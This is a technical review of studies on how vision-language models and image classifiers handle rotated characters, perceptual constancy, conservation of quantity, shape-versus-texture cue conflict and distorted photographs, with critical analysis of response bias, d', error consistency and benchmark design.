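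These values of d' are rough for the models with extreme criteria. Qwen3-VL-8B's false-alarm rate of 0.04% is about six answers in 14,607, and the formula assumes that the evidence varies equally for matching and different pairs. If it doesn't, an estimate based on such rare answers can be very inaccurate. Reluctance still explains much of the apparent failure of Gemini, Molmo2 and the Qwen3 models.

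It also changes the comparison between familiar and unfamiliar scripts. GPT-5.2 accepts more true matches on the 50 scripts (70%) than on printed English letters (53%), but it also accepts more wrong pairs on the 50 scripts. Its d' is highest for printed English (1.74), lower for handwritten English (1.55) and lowest for the 50 scripts (1.40). Gemini is far better at printed English than at anything handwritten, but its d' is about the same for handwritten English (2.30) as for the 50 scripts (2.35). Qiu and colleagues attribute the drop from printed English to the 50 scripts to familiarity, but for Gemini the difference between print and handwriting explains it at least as well.

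### What rewording and examples change

Qiu and colleagues tested for response bias by rewording the question. In one version, the model chose between a statement that both images showed the same character, with one rotated, and a statement that they showed different characters. With this wording, Qwen2.5-VL-32B accepted 81% of rotated printed letters, up from 6%, and still accepted no wrong ones, so its earlier failure on printed letters was almost entirely due to the wording. On the 50 scripts, however, it accepted 89% of true matches, up from 13%, but also 61% of different characters, up from 5%. Its d' rose only from about 0.5 to 0.9, so most of that change came from a greater tendency to answer "same".

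Gemini's results hardly changed across the three wordings. On the 50 scripts, it accepted between 50% and 55% of true matches and about 1% of different characters. Its criterion stayed close to 1 throughout, which indicates a steady response bias, although Qiu and colleagues take the stable results to mean that it has none. The bias appeared even in the version with two statements, which didn't ask for a "yes", so Gemini seems to need unusually strong evidence before it treats two characters as the same.

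Adding examples to the prompt had mixed effects. Two labelled pairs, one a match and one not, made Qwen2.5-VL-32B more likely to answer "yes" on Malayalam characters without improving its discrimination. The same pairs helped GPT-5.2 much more. On Malayalam, it accepted 85% of true matches, up from 34%, while its false alarms rose only from 6% to 9%, so d' increased from 1.1 to 2.4. It improved on five of the six scripts tested and stayed level on the sixth. Gemini became slightly worse on Malayalam, where its acceptance of true matches fell from 38% to 34%.

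The team also showed models a grid with one sample character in four orientations. With the grid, Qwen3-VL-30B accepted 87% of true matches in Malayalam, up from 2%, but it also accepted 77% of different characters, up from none. Its d' was about 0.4 both with and without the grid. Each script supplied only 24 to 47 characters for these tests, so small differences in the results mean little.

### Resized and identical images

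Changes of size cause much less trouble. Qiu and colleagues shrank characters to between 10% and 90% of their original size, left the rest of the image white, and asked the models whether both images showed the same character. The six main models scored above 98% on printed English letters, above 95% on handwritten ones, and between 74% and 83% on the 50 scripts. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, more intricate scripts weren't much harder, with a correlation of only −0.18 between a script's visual complexity and accuracy.

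Here too, accuracy exaggerates the differences between models. Gemini scored 82.6%, GPT-5.2 79.7% and the small Qwen3-VL-8B 76.1%, but all three have a d' between 1.9 and 2.0. Qwen3-VL-8B matches resized characters about as well as the two commercial models but answers "yes" less often.

In the simplest case, where the two images are identical, five of the six models accepted at least 99% of pairs. Qwen2.5-VL-7B accepted only 63% of identical pairs from the 50 scripts. Qiu and colleagues believe this shows that it memorises familiar scripts and does not understand geometry. Their results for pictures are evidence against this explanation. The model accepted 85% of identical sketches but only 7% of identical photographs, and photographs have the most familiar content of all, so unfamiliarity cannot be the reason. Because it also rejected every pair of different photographs, it is probably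 misreading the question or applying an extremely strict criterion.

### What the vision encoder retains

The more a character is rotated, the less similar a vision encoder's numbers for it are to those for the original. This similarity falls most steeply in an encoder called DINOv2. Qiu and colleagues also trained probes to read the angle of rotation, in steps of ten degrees, from the numbers for the two images. The probes were right 78% of the time for the encoder SigLIP, 83% for CLIP and for Qwen2.5-VL-7B's encoder, and 93% for DINOv2, compared with 11% for guessing.

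The encoder whose numbers change most under rotation therefore carries the most readable information about the angle. *Large Vision Models Can Solve Mental Rotation Problems* (Mason, Gjølbye and colleagues, 2025) also reports usable information in vision encoders, with more in the middle layers than in the final ones. Many VLMs pass only a late layer's output to the language model, so they may lose some of this information.

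Information can also be lost after the encoder. In the rotation test on Grantha, an Indian script, Idefics2, an older VLM that uses SigLIP as its encoder, accepted 99.8% of true matches but also 99% of pairs of different characters. Most of the other models answered "no" to nearly everything. Evidently, a language model can largely ignore an object's angle even when that angle can be read from the encoder's output.

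Qiu and colleagues further trained the language model in Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 3,729 sketches with plain descriptions such as "a sketch of a dog", leaving the encoder unchanged. Nothing in the training mentioned rotation. Afterwards the model accepted 81.5% of rotated sketches, up from 12.7%, and still accepted none of the different ones. They conclude that training on the content of sketches gave the language model access to geometry that the encoder already preserved. A simpler explanation fits equally well: the model could just have become more willing to say "yes". The different sketches were so unlike the originals that it could have become much more willing without accepting any of them.

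### The direction and size of a turn

To say how an image has been rotated, a viewer needs information about orientation that they can ignore when naming what it shows. *RotBench* (Niu, Cho and colleagues, 2025) asked models whether a photograph was upright, upside down or on one of its sides. GPT-4o was right for 99% of upright photographs and 93% of upside-down ones, but for 69% of those turned 90 degrees counter-clockwise and 19% of those turned 270 degrees. GPT-5, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro also confused the two sideways positions. Three people who judged 50 of the photographs averaged above 97% accuracy in every position.

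If a model can detect that a photograph is on its side but not which way it was turned, its scores for the two sideways positions can add up to at most 100%, however strongly its answers favor one direction. GPT-4o's scores add up to 88% and Gemini 2.5 Flash's to 74%, so neither result is clear evidence that the model can tell left from right. When Niu and colleagues trained a model on the task, its two sideways scores repeatedly rose and fell in opposite directions, as one would expect if training changed which direction the model favored but not its ability to tell the two apart.

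Newer models have a similar problem with objects on a turntable. Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Rotated, but How Far?*, showed models two views of a product and asked whether the product had turned between them, and how far. GPT-5.4 correctly judged whether it had turned 97.9% of the time. When asked whether the turn was small, medium or large, the model scored 53.1%, compared with 88.9% for people and 33.3% for guessing. People gave the exact angle only 56.5% of the time, but their errors were usually small, such as mistaking 30 degrees for 45. Three open models answered 0, 90 or 180 degrees in at least 91.8% of cases, and did the same when the team removed the images.

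Recognising a rotated image is also different from working out what a rotation would produce. In *Readable Yet Unpredictable*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested models that could read a piece of text both upright and upside down. Given only the original image, the same models almost never predicted how the text would read after a half turn.

### What the human results cover

SERGE's main comparisons include no people, but Qiu and colleagues ran a separate study in which nine participants answered the rotation question for 60 pairs of characters from five scripts: printed English, handwritten English, Greek, Armenian and Malayalam. They got every answer right, taking an average of 2.3 seconds for printed English and 2.9 seconds for Malayalam.

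People's perfect score shows that they understand the question and find it easy, even in a script they presumably cannot read. It provides no human baseline for photographs, sketches, resized characters, identical images or the other 47 scripts. Because people made no errors, the results also cannot show whether the same pairs are hard for people and models.

*Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses* (2022) cites a 1985 experiment in which people took steadily longer to recognise an object the further it was rotated from upright. People's invariance to rotation therefore takes extra work, which shows up in response times but not in a score of 100%. Mason and colleagues report a similar pattern in vision encoders: harder rotations and hidden parts made the task more difficult, much as they lengthen people's reaction times. The same comparison isn't possible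 with SERGE because Qiu and colleagues averaged their participants' times over all angles.

### Constant colour, size and shape

A white wall reflects yellow light at sunset and a distant car takes up little of an image, yet people see a white wall and a full-sized car. Psychologists call this perceptual constancy. *Probing Perceptual Constancy in Large Vision-Language Models* (Sun, Wang et al., 2025) tested 155 VLMs for it with 236 small experiments, mostly based on photographs and videos. Average accuracy was 72% for shape, 59% for colour and 58% for size. Accuracy rose by about 12 percentage points with each tenfold increase in parameters.

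The study had no human group, but its items come from a larger benchmark that did, presented by Li, Gao and colleagues (2024) in *Core Knowledge Deficits in Multi-Modal Language Models*. People scored 90.7% on perceptual constancy, compared with 87.8% for OpenAI's o1, the best of the models listed, and 81.2% for GPT-4o. On average, the models scored well below people, but by early 2025 the best were already close.

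It is less clear what these scores measure. One colour item shows a bridge by day and by night and asks whether the bridge's actual colour has changed. The right answer is "no", as it is for the other examples of this kind that Sun and colleagues print. They describe no matching items in which someone has repainted the bridge. If most colour items are like this one, always answering "no" would score close to 100% and always answering "yes" close to zero. Several models scored only about 20% on colour. A model that guessed without seeing the images would get about half of such questions right, so scores this low suggest that the models tended to answer "yes" or that the scoring program could not read their answers.

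The same uncertainty affects the comparison between shape, colour and size. Sun and colleagues suggest that shape constancy is easier because a model can rely on simple geometric regularities, whereas colour and size constancy require it to account for lighting and depth. That is plausible, but there were only about 30 shape items, and a different mix of correct answers could produce the same gap.

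Li and colleagues did check 45 items from across the whole benchmark in this way, altering the images so that the same question had the opposite answer. People did about equally well on both versions, but almost no model did. Many models, including GPT-4o, one of the strongest at the time, did well on the originals and worse than chance on the altered versions. Others did the reverse. Larger models weren't reliably better at handling both versions.

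### Quantities that stay the same and quantities that change

Children gradually learn that pouring water into a taller glass does not make more of it, an understanding the psychologist Jean Piaget called conservation. Luo, Li and colleagues (2026) tested 112 VLMs for it in *Vision Language Models Cannot Reason About Physical Transformation*. They filmed 192 videos in which someone spread out a row of coins, moved a straw, poured liquid into a glass of another shape or reshaped a lump of playdough, all without changing the quantity. In 192 matching control videos, the experimenter changed the quantity by adding a coin, altering the length of an extendable straw, leaving some liquid behind or keeping some of the dough in their hand.

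The models saw between 3 and 16 frames from each video. They then chose one of three answers: the two quantities were the same, one was larger, or the other was larger. Six people answered 864 of the same questions from the same frames and were right 98.35% of the time.

Across the 112 models, accuracy on items where the quantity stayed the same had a correlation of −0.51 with accuracy on items where it changed. We would expect a negative correlation if the models differed mainly in how often they answered "the same". If they differed mainly in how well they followed the videos, the correlation should have been positive. The table compares people and some of the models with two simple strategies.

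| Who answers | Right when unchanged (%) | Right when changed (%) | Average (%) | Both right in a matched pair (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 98.6 | 98.2 | 98.4 | 96.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.3 | 43.9 | 69.1 | 41.2 |
| GPT-5 | 91.5 | 35.8 | 63.7 | 33.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 64.6 | 52.1 | 58.3 | 31.2 |
| InternVL3.5-1B-MPO | 96.4 | 2.5 | 49.4 | 1.6 |
| Always "the same" | 100 | 0 | 50 | 0 |
| Random guessing | 33.3 | 33.3 | 33.3 | 11.1 |

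InternVL3.5-1B-MPO, a very small model, beats GPT-5 and nearly matches people when the quantity is unchanged, because it answers "the same" almost every time. It still ranks 20th of the 112 models by average accuracy, and only the 19 models above it do better than someone who always gives that answer.

Scoring by pairs removes this advantage, because a fixed answer is always wrong for one of the two videos. Luo and colleagues report that only three models exceed chance by this measure, but they set chance at 33.3%, the rate for guessing on a single question. Two independent guesses are both right only 11.1% of the time, and at least 20 models exceed that. The best models therefore get some information from the videos, though far less than people do. Gemini's d' for telling unchanged from changed quantities is at least 1.4, compared with at least 4.3 for people.

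To find out why models prefer the answer "the same", the team replaced the frames with blank white images. Models then answered "the same" in roughly 70% to 85% of cases. With real videos for which "the same" was correct, they gave that answer only about 60% of the time. Evidently, the wording of the question alone leads models to assume that nothing has changed, perhaps because descriptions of Piaget's experiments are common in their training text. Seeing the videos makes them less likely to assume this, but often when "the same" is the correct answer.

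Showing models more frames did not reliably help, and asking them to describe the events first made them slightly worse at judging number and length. When Qwen2.5-VL-7B wrongly answered "same", it was more confident and attended more to the first frame than when it answered changed items correctly. This suggests that the model settled on the starting state and failed to update it, though the analysis covered only this model.

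Gemini 2.5 Pro was tested in both this study and SERGE, and showed opposite biases. It accepted only 55% of rotated characters as the same, with a strict criterion for answering "same" (c = 1.05). With quantities, it was right 94% of the time when nothing had changed and 44% of the time when something had. If most of its errors on the changed items were "the same", as the overall pattern suggests, its criterion was lenient, at about −0.9. A model's tendency to say "same" therefore varies between tests, so an experimenter can't measure it once and subtract it, and each test needs its own items with the opposite correct answer.

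### What makes a good control

Such items are useful only if a model can't get them right by a shortcut. The different photographs in SERGE allow one, because they differ from the originals in almost everything. In their classic 1971 experiments on how people rotate objects in their minds, Roger Shepard and Jacqueline Metzler used mirror images instead. A mirror image of a dog has the same colours, parts and background as the original, but no rotation of the picture turns one into the other. A model that answers "yes" because both pictures show the same dog would get it wrong.

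For colour constancy, the equivalent would be a bridge repainted and then photographed at night, so that both the paint and the light have changed. Rayeed and colleagues applied the same principle when testing whether models can tell if two photographs show the same wild animal. Judging by overall appearance gave the right answer in one set of pairs, didn't help in another, and gave the wrong answer in the hardest set. A model that identifies individuals by their markings should do about equally well on all three, while a model that relies on overall appearance should do worse on each successive set.

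Controls of this kind would also help explain Qwen2.5-VL-7B's sudden success with rotated sketches after training on descriptions. The model should reject mirror images if it had learned to use the geometry in its encoder's output, but would accept them too if it had only become more likely to answer "yes".

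## Shape against texture

Rotating or shrinking a photograph of a cat leaves both its outline and its fur intact, so neither change can show whether an observer recognises the cat by its outline or its fur. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2018), Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues made pictures that combine the outline of one object with the surface of another. One has the outline of a cat and the skin of an elephant. People call it a cat, but ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, gave "Indian elephant" a probability of 63.9%, and its next two guesses were a lemur and a black swan.

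The researchers made 1,280 of these cue-conflict images with style transfer, a technique that repaints one image with the surface patterns of another. They took the outlines from 160 photographs of objects and the textures from 48 pictures of animal skin or fur, or of many copies of an object side by side. In 80 images, the shape and texture belonged to the same category, which left 1,200 real conflicts. Participants saw each image briefly and had to click on one of 16 categories. The researchers did not mention shape or texture in the instructions and told participants that no answer was right or wrong. The classifiers chose among the same 16 categories.

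If S is the number of answers that name the shape and T the number that name the texture, then

shape bias = S / (S + T).

Suppose an observer sees 100 images and names the shape in 60, the texture in 20 and something else in the other 20, for instance by calling the cat with elephant skin a bear. The shape bias is 60/80, or 75%. An observer who names the shape in 6 images, the texture in 2 and something else in 92 also scores 75%, because the formula leaves out every answer that fits neither cue. The score can also rise while recognition gets worse. If the first observer stopped recognising textures and named something else in those 20 images too, the shape bias would rise to 100%, although the number of shapes named would still be 60.

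### The 2018 result

People named the shape in 95.9% of the answers that matched either the shape or the texture. The figure was 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16. All four are convolutional neural networks (CNNs), which analyse an image by combining information from small neighbouring regions. They were trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 categories.

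A classifier that relies on texture differs from people in two ways. If a cat's fur becomes elephant skin, people still answer "cat" but the classifier switches to "elephant". If an elephant's outline becomes a cat's while the skin stays the same, people change their answer but the classifier may not, an error called excessive invariance.

Geirhos and colleagues suspected that the networks relied on texture because it was enough to classify ImageNet images. A modified network that could only use patches of 9 × 9 pixels had the right ImageNet category among its top five guesses 70.0% of the time. The team then repainted all of ImageNet in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer indicated the category. On these images, the small-patch network's top-five accuracy was only 10.0%. An ordinary ResNet-50 trained on the repainted images had a shape bias of 81%, compared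 with 22% when trained on the originals, so the preference for texture came largely from the training images rather than the network's design.

### Vision-language models and their encoders

In *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?*, Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues (2024) ran the same test on VLMs. They asked each model "Which option best describes the image?", listed the 16 categories and told it to answer with a letter. The 19 VLMs that followed these instructions had shape biases between 47.9% and 73.8%. When they asked for a short description instead, shape bias averaged 63.9%, close to the 61.6% for multiple choice. Rewording the multiple-choice question for one model, LLaVA-NeXT 7B, changed its score by only one percentage point.

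The published scores also allow a rough reconstruction of how often each observer named the shape, the texture or neither.

| Observer | Shape (%) | Texture (%) | Neither (%) | Shape bias (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | about 77 | about 3 | about 20 | 96 |
| InstructBLIP Vicuna-7B | 53.3 | 18.9 | 27.8 | 73.8 |
| InternVL-Chat 1.1 | 61.0 | 28.3 | 10.7 | 68.3 |
| LLaVA-NeXT 7B | 48.9 | 33.7 | 17.4 | 59.2 |
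| GPT-4V | 33.4 | 36.3 | 30.3 | 47.9 |
| ResNet-50 | 15.0 | 52.3 | 32.7 | 22.3 |

InstructBLIP has the highest shape bias of the VLMs, but InternVL-Chat 1.1 gives more answers that match the shape. InstructBLIP scores higher only because fewer of its answers match the texture and more match neither cue. GPT-4V's "neither" column includes its refusals, which affected about a tenth of the images.

Gavrikov and colleagues conclude that VLMs favour shape more than purely visual models do. This is true compared with ResNet-50, but much less so compared with the VLMs' own vision encoders. The team tested the encoders of 11 VLMs on their own by finding which category name best matched each image. The VLMs' shape biases differed from their encoders' by between −9.5 and +7.4 percentage points. Only four of these differences were statistically significant, two in each direction, and all 11 average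 almost exactly zero. CLIP's larger encoders, which many of these VLMs use, already have a shape bias of about 60%.

Training on images paired with text does not produce this preference for shape by itself. A version of CLIP built on ResNet-50 scored about 20%, no better than the ordinary ResNet-50. The CLIP encoders that score 60% are vision transformers, which can relate distant parts of an image directly. One of them fell to 32.1% after further training on ImageNet, so the preference depends on both the network's design and its training. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) does report a marked shift towards shape when language guides an encoder's training, but its test was made from small, low-resolution images.

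### What the language model adds

The language model changes individual answers even when the overall preference for shape or texture stays the same. With only the shape answer counted as correct, the error consistency between a VLM and its own encoder ranged from 0.51 to 0.79. Gavrikov and colleagues infer that at least 20% of decisions could differ, but error consistency measures agreement beyond chance, not the percentage of decisions that match. When about half of the answers are correct, as they were for most of these models, these values correspond to only one of the two giving the shape answer on roughly 11% to 24% of images.

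Gavrikov and colleagues also examined how three VLMs distributed probability across the possible answers. The models put nearly all of it on one letter, and the second most likely answer usually didn't match the other cue. In LLaVA-NeXT 7B, the top two answers included both shape and texture in only 17.7% of cases. The researchers conclude that the encoder passes on both cues and that the language model suppresses one. A simpler possibility is that training a model to give short, definite answers makes it produce a single answer, whether that answer matches shape or texture. Their comparison of two training stages of LLaVA-1.5 7B fits this explanation. Training the model to follow instructions raised the share of captions that named exactly one of the 16 categories from 54% to 74%, while the shape bias stayed at about 61%.

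Prompts give better evidence that the unused cue remains available. Asking a model to "identify the primary texture in the image" usually lowered its shape bias, whereas asking for the primary shape often changed little. The researchers then had another language model write prompts repeatedly, using the scores of earlier ones as feedback. The best prompts moved InternVL-Chat 1.1's shape bias from 68% to as low as 49% and as high as 72%. Overall accuracy hardly changed, so the prompts mostly made the model switch cues rather than fail. However, the search used the test images, so the prompts might work less well on new ones.

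Instructions can shift people towards texture, as they can models. In a control experiment by Geirhos and colleagues, people told to identify the texture and ignore the shape still had a shape bias of about 70%, compared with 96% without such instructions. No prompt brought a VLM close to that 96%.

Changing the image affects shape bias much more than changing the prompt does. Cutting the images into small squares and shuffling the squares lowered LLaVA-NeXT 7B's shape bias to 8.4%, and adding visual noise raised it to 89.5%, though both changes made the model less accurate.

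All these VLMs date from 2023 and early 2024, and there seem to be no published cue-conflict scores for the leading VLMs of late 2026. In Tür and colleagues' ratings of altered objects, deformed shapes generally mattered more than new textures, which suggests that somewhat newer models still lean towards shape.

### Preference and reliance

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) argue in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* that forcing a model to choose between conflicting cues measures which cue it prefers, not how much it relies on that cue. A model may follow the more conspicuous cue and still do perfectly well without it on ordinary photographs. They also object that the "textures" in the test images contain colours and pieces of outline, and cover the background as well as the object. They add that human participants answered by clicking on icons that showed silhouettes,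 which may have nudged them towards answering by shape.

Two other studies support the complaints about the images. Tartaglini, Vong and Lake (2022), in *A Developmentally-Inspired Examination of Shape versus Texture Bias in Machines*, gradually replaced the textured background with white. They measured whether a model's internal numbers for an image were closer to those for an image with the same shape or one with the same texture. ResNet-50 matched images by shape 2% of the time with the full background and slightly more than half the time without it. CLIP and the other vision transformers reached 70% to 80%. One weakness of the method is that an untrained ResNet-50 also matched images by shape much more often than by texture.

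In *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026), Kim, Lee and colleagues had 88 people identify the shapes and textures in such images. Agreement between participants was 0.73 for shapes but only 0.29 for textures, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. People may therefore appear to prefer shape partly because they could not recognise some of the textures.

Burgert and colleagues instead weakened one cue at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. They used 800 ordinary photographs from the same 16 categories. To disrupt overall shape, they cut each photograph into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffled the pieces. A 6 × 6 grid also broke up local shape, such as the contours of an ear or a wheel. To reduce the other cues, they smoothed away fine texture with a filter that kept most edges, or removed colour by converting the photographs to greyscale. Twenty people saw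 the photographs for 200 milliseconds and chose from written category names instead of icons. The table shows the percentage of their original accuracy that people and models kept.

| Observer | 3 × 3 shuffle | 6 × 6 shuffle | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| CLIP | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |
| ViT (a vision transformer) | 93.0 | 63.6 | 92.1 | 97.7 |
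| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |

Breaking up local shapes in the images reduced the basic ResNet-50's accuracy far more than smoothing textures did. Burgert and colleagues conclude that CNNs rely mainly on local shape and are not inherently biased towards texture, and that better training reduces their reliance on local shape.

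The experiment does not quite show that texture matters less than shape, because the edits differed in strength. By the researchers' own measures, a smoothing filter nearly identical to the one used left about 52% of the fine texture in place, while the 6 × 6 shuffle left only 18% of the shape. Comparing people and networks on the same edit avoids this problem, and it supports part of the 2018 claim. When images were smoothed, the basic ResNet-50 lost 20.5% of its accuracy and people lost only 2.1%. Blurred contours may explain some of the network's loss, but it evidently needed fine surface detail much more than people did.

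The two teams also use "texture" differently. Geirhos and colleagues count a picture of many bottles side by side as a texture, whereas Burgert and colleagues would count the contours of each bottle as local shape. A network that recognises an elephant by the folds in its skin could be described as using either texture or local shape. Both sets of results are consistent with older CNNs depending heavily on small-scale detail, but they do not support the idea that CNNs must prefer texture, since training changes the result so much. CLIP's profile was the closest to people's, but the study did not include VLMs that answer in text.

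Later work has either claimed less or changed the test. *The Shape of Events* (2026) reports that a new training method made a model choose shape more often, but describes this as a shift in preference, not a reduction in the model's reliance on texture. Kim and colleagues showed models cleaned-up images of one cue at a time instead of images in which shape and texture conflict. They measured how highly the model ranked the right category among all 1,000, which avoids discarding wrong answers. The standard ResNet-50's preference for texture fell from 0.77 on the old images to 0.49 on the new ones (0.5 means no preference). OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, and DINOv2 both preferred shape. Some movement towards balance is to be expected, because the team picked categories and images in which both cues were easy to recognise.

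### Shape bias and human-like errors

If models and people fail on different images because models rely on texture, a stronger shape bias should make the models' errors more human-like. In an appendix to their paper on error consistency, Geirhos and colleagues compared four networks with people on the cue-conflict images.

| Shape bias (%) | Error consistency with people |
|---|---|
| 20.5 | 0.066 |
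| 21.4 | 0.068 |
| 34.7 | 0.098 |
| 81.4 | 0.195 |

Error consistency with people roughly triples from the first network to the last, but people reach 0.331 with one another on the same images. Much of the rise may be a side effect of the scoring, which counted only the shape answer as correct. An ordinary ResNet-50 was correct on 18% of the images and people on about 78%. With accuracies that far apart, error consistency cannot exceed about 0.12, whereas a network that named the shape in half of the images could reach about 0.45. Stronger shape bias therefore raises the maximum possible consistency with people, and the low scores of the texture-led networks are weak evidence of whether the same shapes are difficult for them and for people.

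The difference between the two measures is clearer in newer models. *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (Wolff, Klein and colleagues, 2026) reports shape bias on the cue-conflict images and error consistency across 17 sets of altered images.

| Observer | Shape bias (%) | Error consistency with people |
|---|---|---|
| People | 96 | 0.43 |
| Imagen | 99 | 0.31 |
| ViT-22B | 87 | 0.26 |
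| OpenCLIP ViT-H-14 | 60 | 0.28 |
| OpenCLIP ViT-H-14, images blurred | 96 | 0.37 |

Imagen, an image generator adapted to classify pictures, has a slightly stronger shape bias than people, but its error consistency with people is well below that between people. ViT-22B has a much stronger shape bias than OpenCLIP and slightly lower error consistency with people. Blurring the images raised OpenCLIP's shape bias to the human level without any retraining. With still more blur, its shape bias kept rising while its error consistency with people fell.

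Shape bias is also an average across object categories, and *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026) found that the balance between shape and texture answers varies considerably among them. A model could therefore match people's average while preferring texture for some objects that people recognise by shape.

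## Blurred, noisy and otherwise distorted photographs

Fog, a shaky camera or heavy compression can make a photograph harder to read without changing what is in it. Mild distortion is a meaning-preserving change, because people still name the same object. As the distortion gets stronger, people start to make mistakes, and eventually they can only guess. Comparing models with people therefore means measuring both how often a model still names the object and whether it fails on the same images as people. Models have become much better at naming the object, but the overlap between the images they get wrong and the images people get wrong has grown much less.

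Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021) released the model-vs-human benchmark in *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*. Ninety people gave 85,120 responses to 17 sets of altered images. Twelve sets used distortions such as blur, noise, low contrast and rotation. The other five were sketches, silhouettes, edge drawings, photographs repainted in the style of paintings, and the cue-conflict images described above. Participants saw each image for 200 milliseconds and chose one of 16 categories. The team tested 52 models on the same images.

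The most accurate model, Noisy Student, was trained on 300 million images. It was right 82.9% of the time, well above people's average, but its error consistency with people was only 0.17. A standard ResNet-50 was right 55.9% of the time and had a slightly higher error consistency, 0.21. CLIP had the highest, 0.28, and was right 70.8% of the time. Error consistency between people is about 0.43 on these sets.

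The models' errors were much more similar to each other's. On sketches, ResNet-50 and VGG-16, two networks of different design, had an error consistency of 0.74. Two copies of ResNet-50, one trained on ordinary ImageNet photographs and the other on repainted ones, had an error consistency of only 0.44. Geirhos and colleagues suspect that models trained on the same images learn the same shortcuts and so make similar errors.

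On five of the sets (sketches, silhouettes, edge drawings, cue-conflict images and blurred photographs), people were more accurate than most models, and more accurate models also made more human-like errors. On the other 12, where leading models had overtaken people, more accurate models did not make more human-like errors. This contrast arises partly because a difference in accuracy between a model and people limits their error consistency. The highest possible score rises as a model approaches human accuracy and falls again once it overtakes people. Klein and colleagues recommend using images that people get right half the time. Error consistency then equals the share of people's successes and failures that a model in effect copies, whatever the model's own accuracy.

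### Distortions that models have already seen

An out-of-distribution image is of a kind that is rare or absent in a model's training data. For years, researchers usually took such images from ImageNet-C, a 2019 benchmark that adds noise, blur, weather effects and digital faults such as JPEG compression to ImageNet photographs. These distortions are rare in the clean ImageNet photographs, but training sets of billions of web images contain all of them. A high score on ImageNet-C may therefore only show that a model was trained on similar images.

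Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, give three pieces of evidence that web training data already contains distortions like ImageNet-C's. They searched LAION-400M, a collection of 400 million captioned web images, for the names of those distortions and easily found similar pictures. Recent models have also nearly stopped improving on ImageNet-C, though a test can be easy for other reasons. Finally, they calculated the Fréchet inception distance, which compares two sets of images by the average and spread of the numbers an encoder produces for them, and is zero if these match. The distance from LAION's images was about 40 for ImageNet-C and about 70 for the team's own benchmark, LAION-C.

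LAION-C has six distortions that the team designed to be rare online, each at five strengths.

| Distortion | What it does to the photograph | From weakest to strongest |
|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | Replaces each tile with a piece of another photograph of similar average colour | Tiles get larger |
| Glitched | Shifts rectangular regions sideways and separates the colour channels | 4 to 20 regions |
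| Vertical lines | Redraws the picture as short strokes in the local average colour | 224 to 60 columns of strokes |
| Geometric shapes | Covers the picture with circles, squares and stars | Shapes hide 62% to 93% of the object |
| Stickers | Covers the picture with small patches of other photographs | Patches hide 66% to 92% of the object |
| Luminance checkerboard | Lightens and darkens alternate cells of a grid | Brightness changes by 50 to as much as 255 |

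Photo mosaics and glitch art exist on the web, so distorted images like these are probably rare in training data rather than absent. The team applied every distortion at every strength to 4,368 ImageNet photographs in 16 categories, which gave 131,040 images. They set the strengths so that, at the highest level, either people or a mid-sized vision transformer could only guess.

### Accuracy on LAION-C

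Li and colleagues tested 58 vision models on these images. They also tested two commercial VLMs, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, on a sample of 48,000; newer versions have long since replaced both. Nineteen people classified 600 images each, with 2.5 seconds to look at each image and two more to choose a category. They earned a bonus for each block of trials in which they did well. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, averaged over the five strengths of distortion. EVA-G, a very large vision model, had the highest overall accuracy.

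| Distortion | Average person | Best person | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Pro | EVA-G |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 50.8 | 58.0 | 42.8 | 34.9 | 48.8 |
| Vertical lines | 43.6 | 55.3 | 45.4 | 37.0 | 53.6 |
| Glitched | 71.0 | 78.7 | 65.1 | 46.2 | 70.8 |
| Luminance checkerboard | 53.1 | 63.4 | 80.1 | 84.4 | 97.2 |
| Geometric shapes | 34.3 | 40.4 | 54.2 | 60.9 | 81.0 |
| Stickers | 29.1 | 35.7 | 36.5 | 38.1 | 53.4 |
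| **All six** | **47.0** | **55.2** | **54.1** | **50.2** | **67.5** |

The best models beat the best people overall, and GPT-4o almost matches them. However, EVA-G's advantage comes entirely from the checkerboard, the shapes and the stickers. On the other three distortions (mosaics, vertical lines and glitches), the best person leads it by 2 to 9 percentage points. Gemini is well behind the average person on all three, and far ahead on the rest. The overall average therefore depends heavily on which distortions LAION-C includes.

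The "best person" is also a composite. Each participant saw only two of the six distortions, so about six people saw each one. The 55.2% is the average of the highest scores on each of the six distortions. A larger group would probably have produced a somewhat higher figure.

Li and colleagues suggest why models do so well when most of the object is hidden. Some, including EVA-G, learned by filling in missing parts of images, which is good practice for recognizing objects partly covered by shapes or stickers. Models may also use whatever background remains visible, such as water around a boat. The two VLMs, GPT-4o and Gemini, sometimes made mistakes that people would not. Shown a fish with the mildest mosaic distortion, Gemini answered "dog" and described a head and front legs. When the two VLMs failed on images with stickers, they usually named something shown on the stickers.

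### The information left in the images

The low scores might mean that the strongest distortions destroy everything that identifies the object. To test this, Li and colleagues took a large vision transformer trained on two billion web images and trained it further on about 336,000 other photographs altered by the six LAION-C distortions.

| Distortion | Before training on it (%) | After (%) | Best person (%) |
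|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 45.2 | 80.6 | 58.0 |
| Vertical lines | 51.2 | 93.6 | 55.3 |
| Glitched | 69.8 | 96.8 | 78.7 |
| Luminance checkerboard | 88.2 | 97.8 | 63.4 |
| Geometric shapes | 64.4 | 89.8 | 40.4 |
| Stickers | 24.6 | 67.4 | 35.7 |
| No distortion | 99.8 | 99.2 | – |

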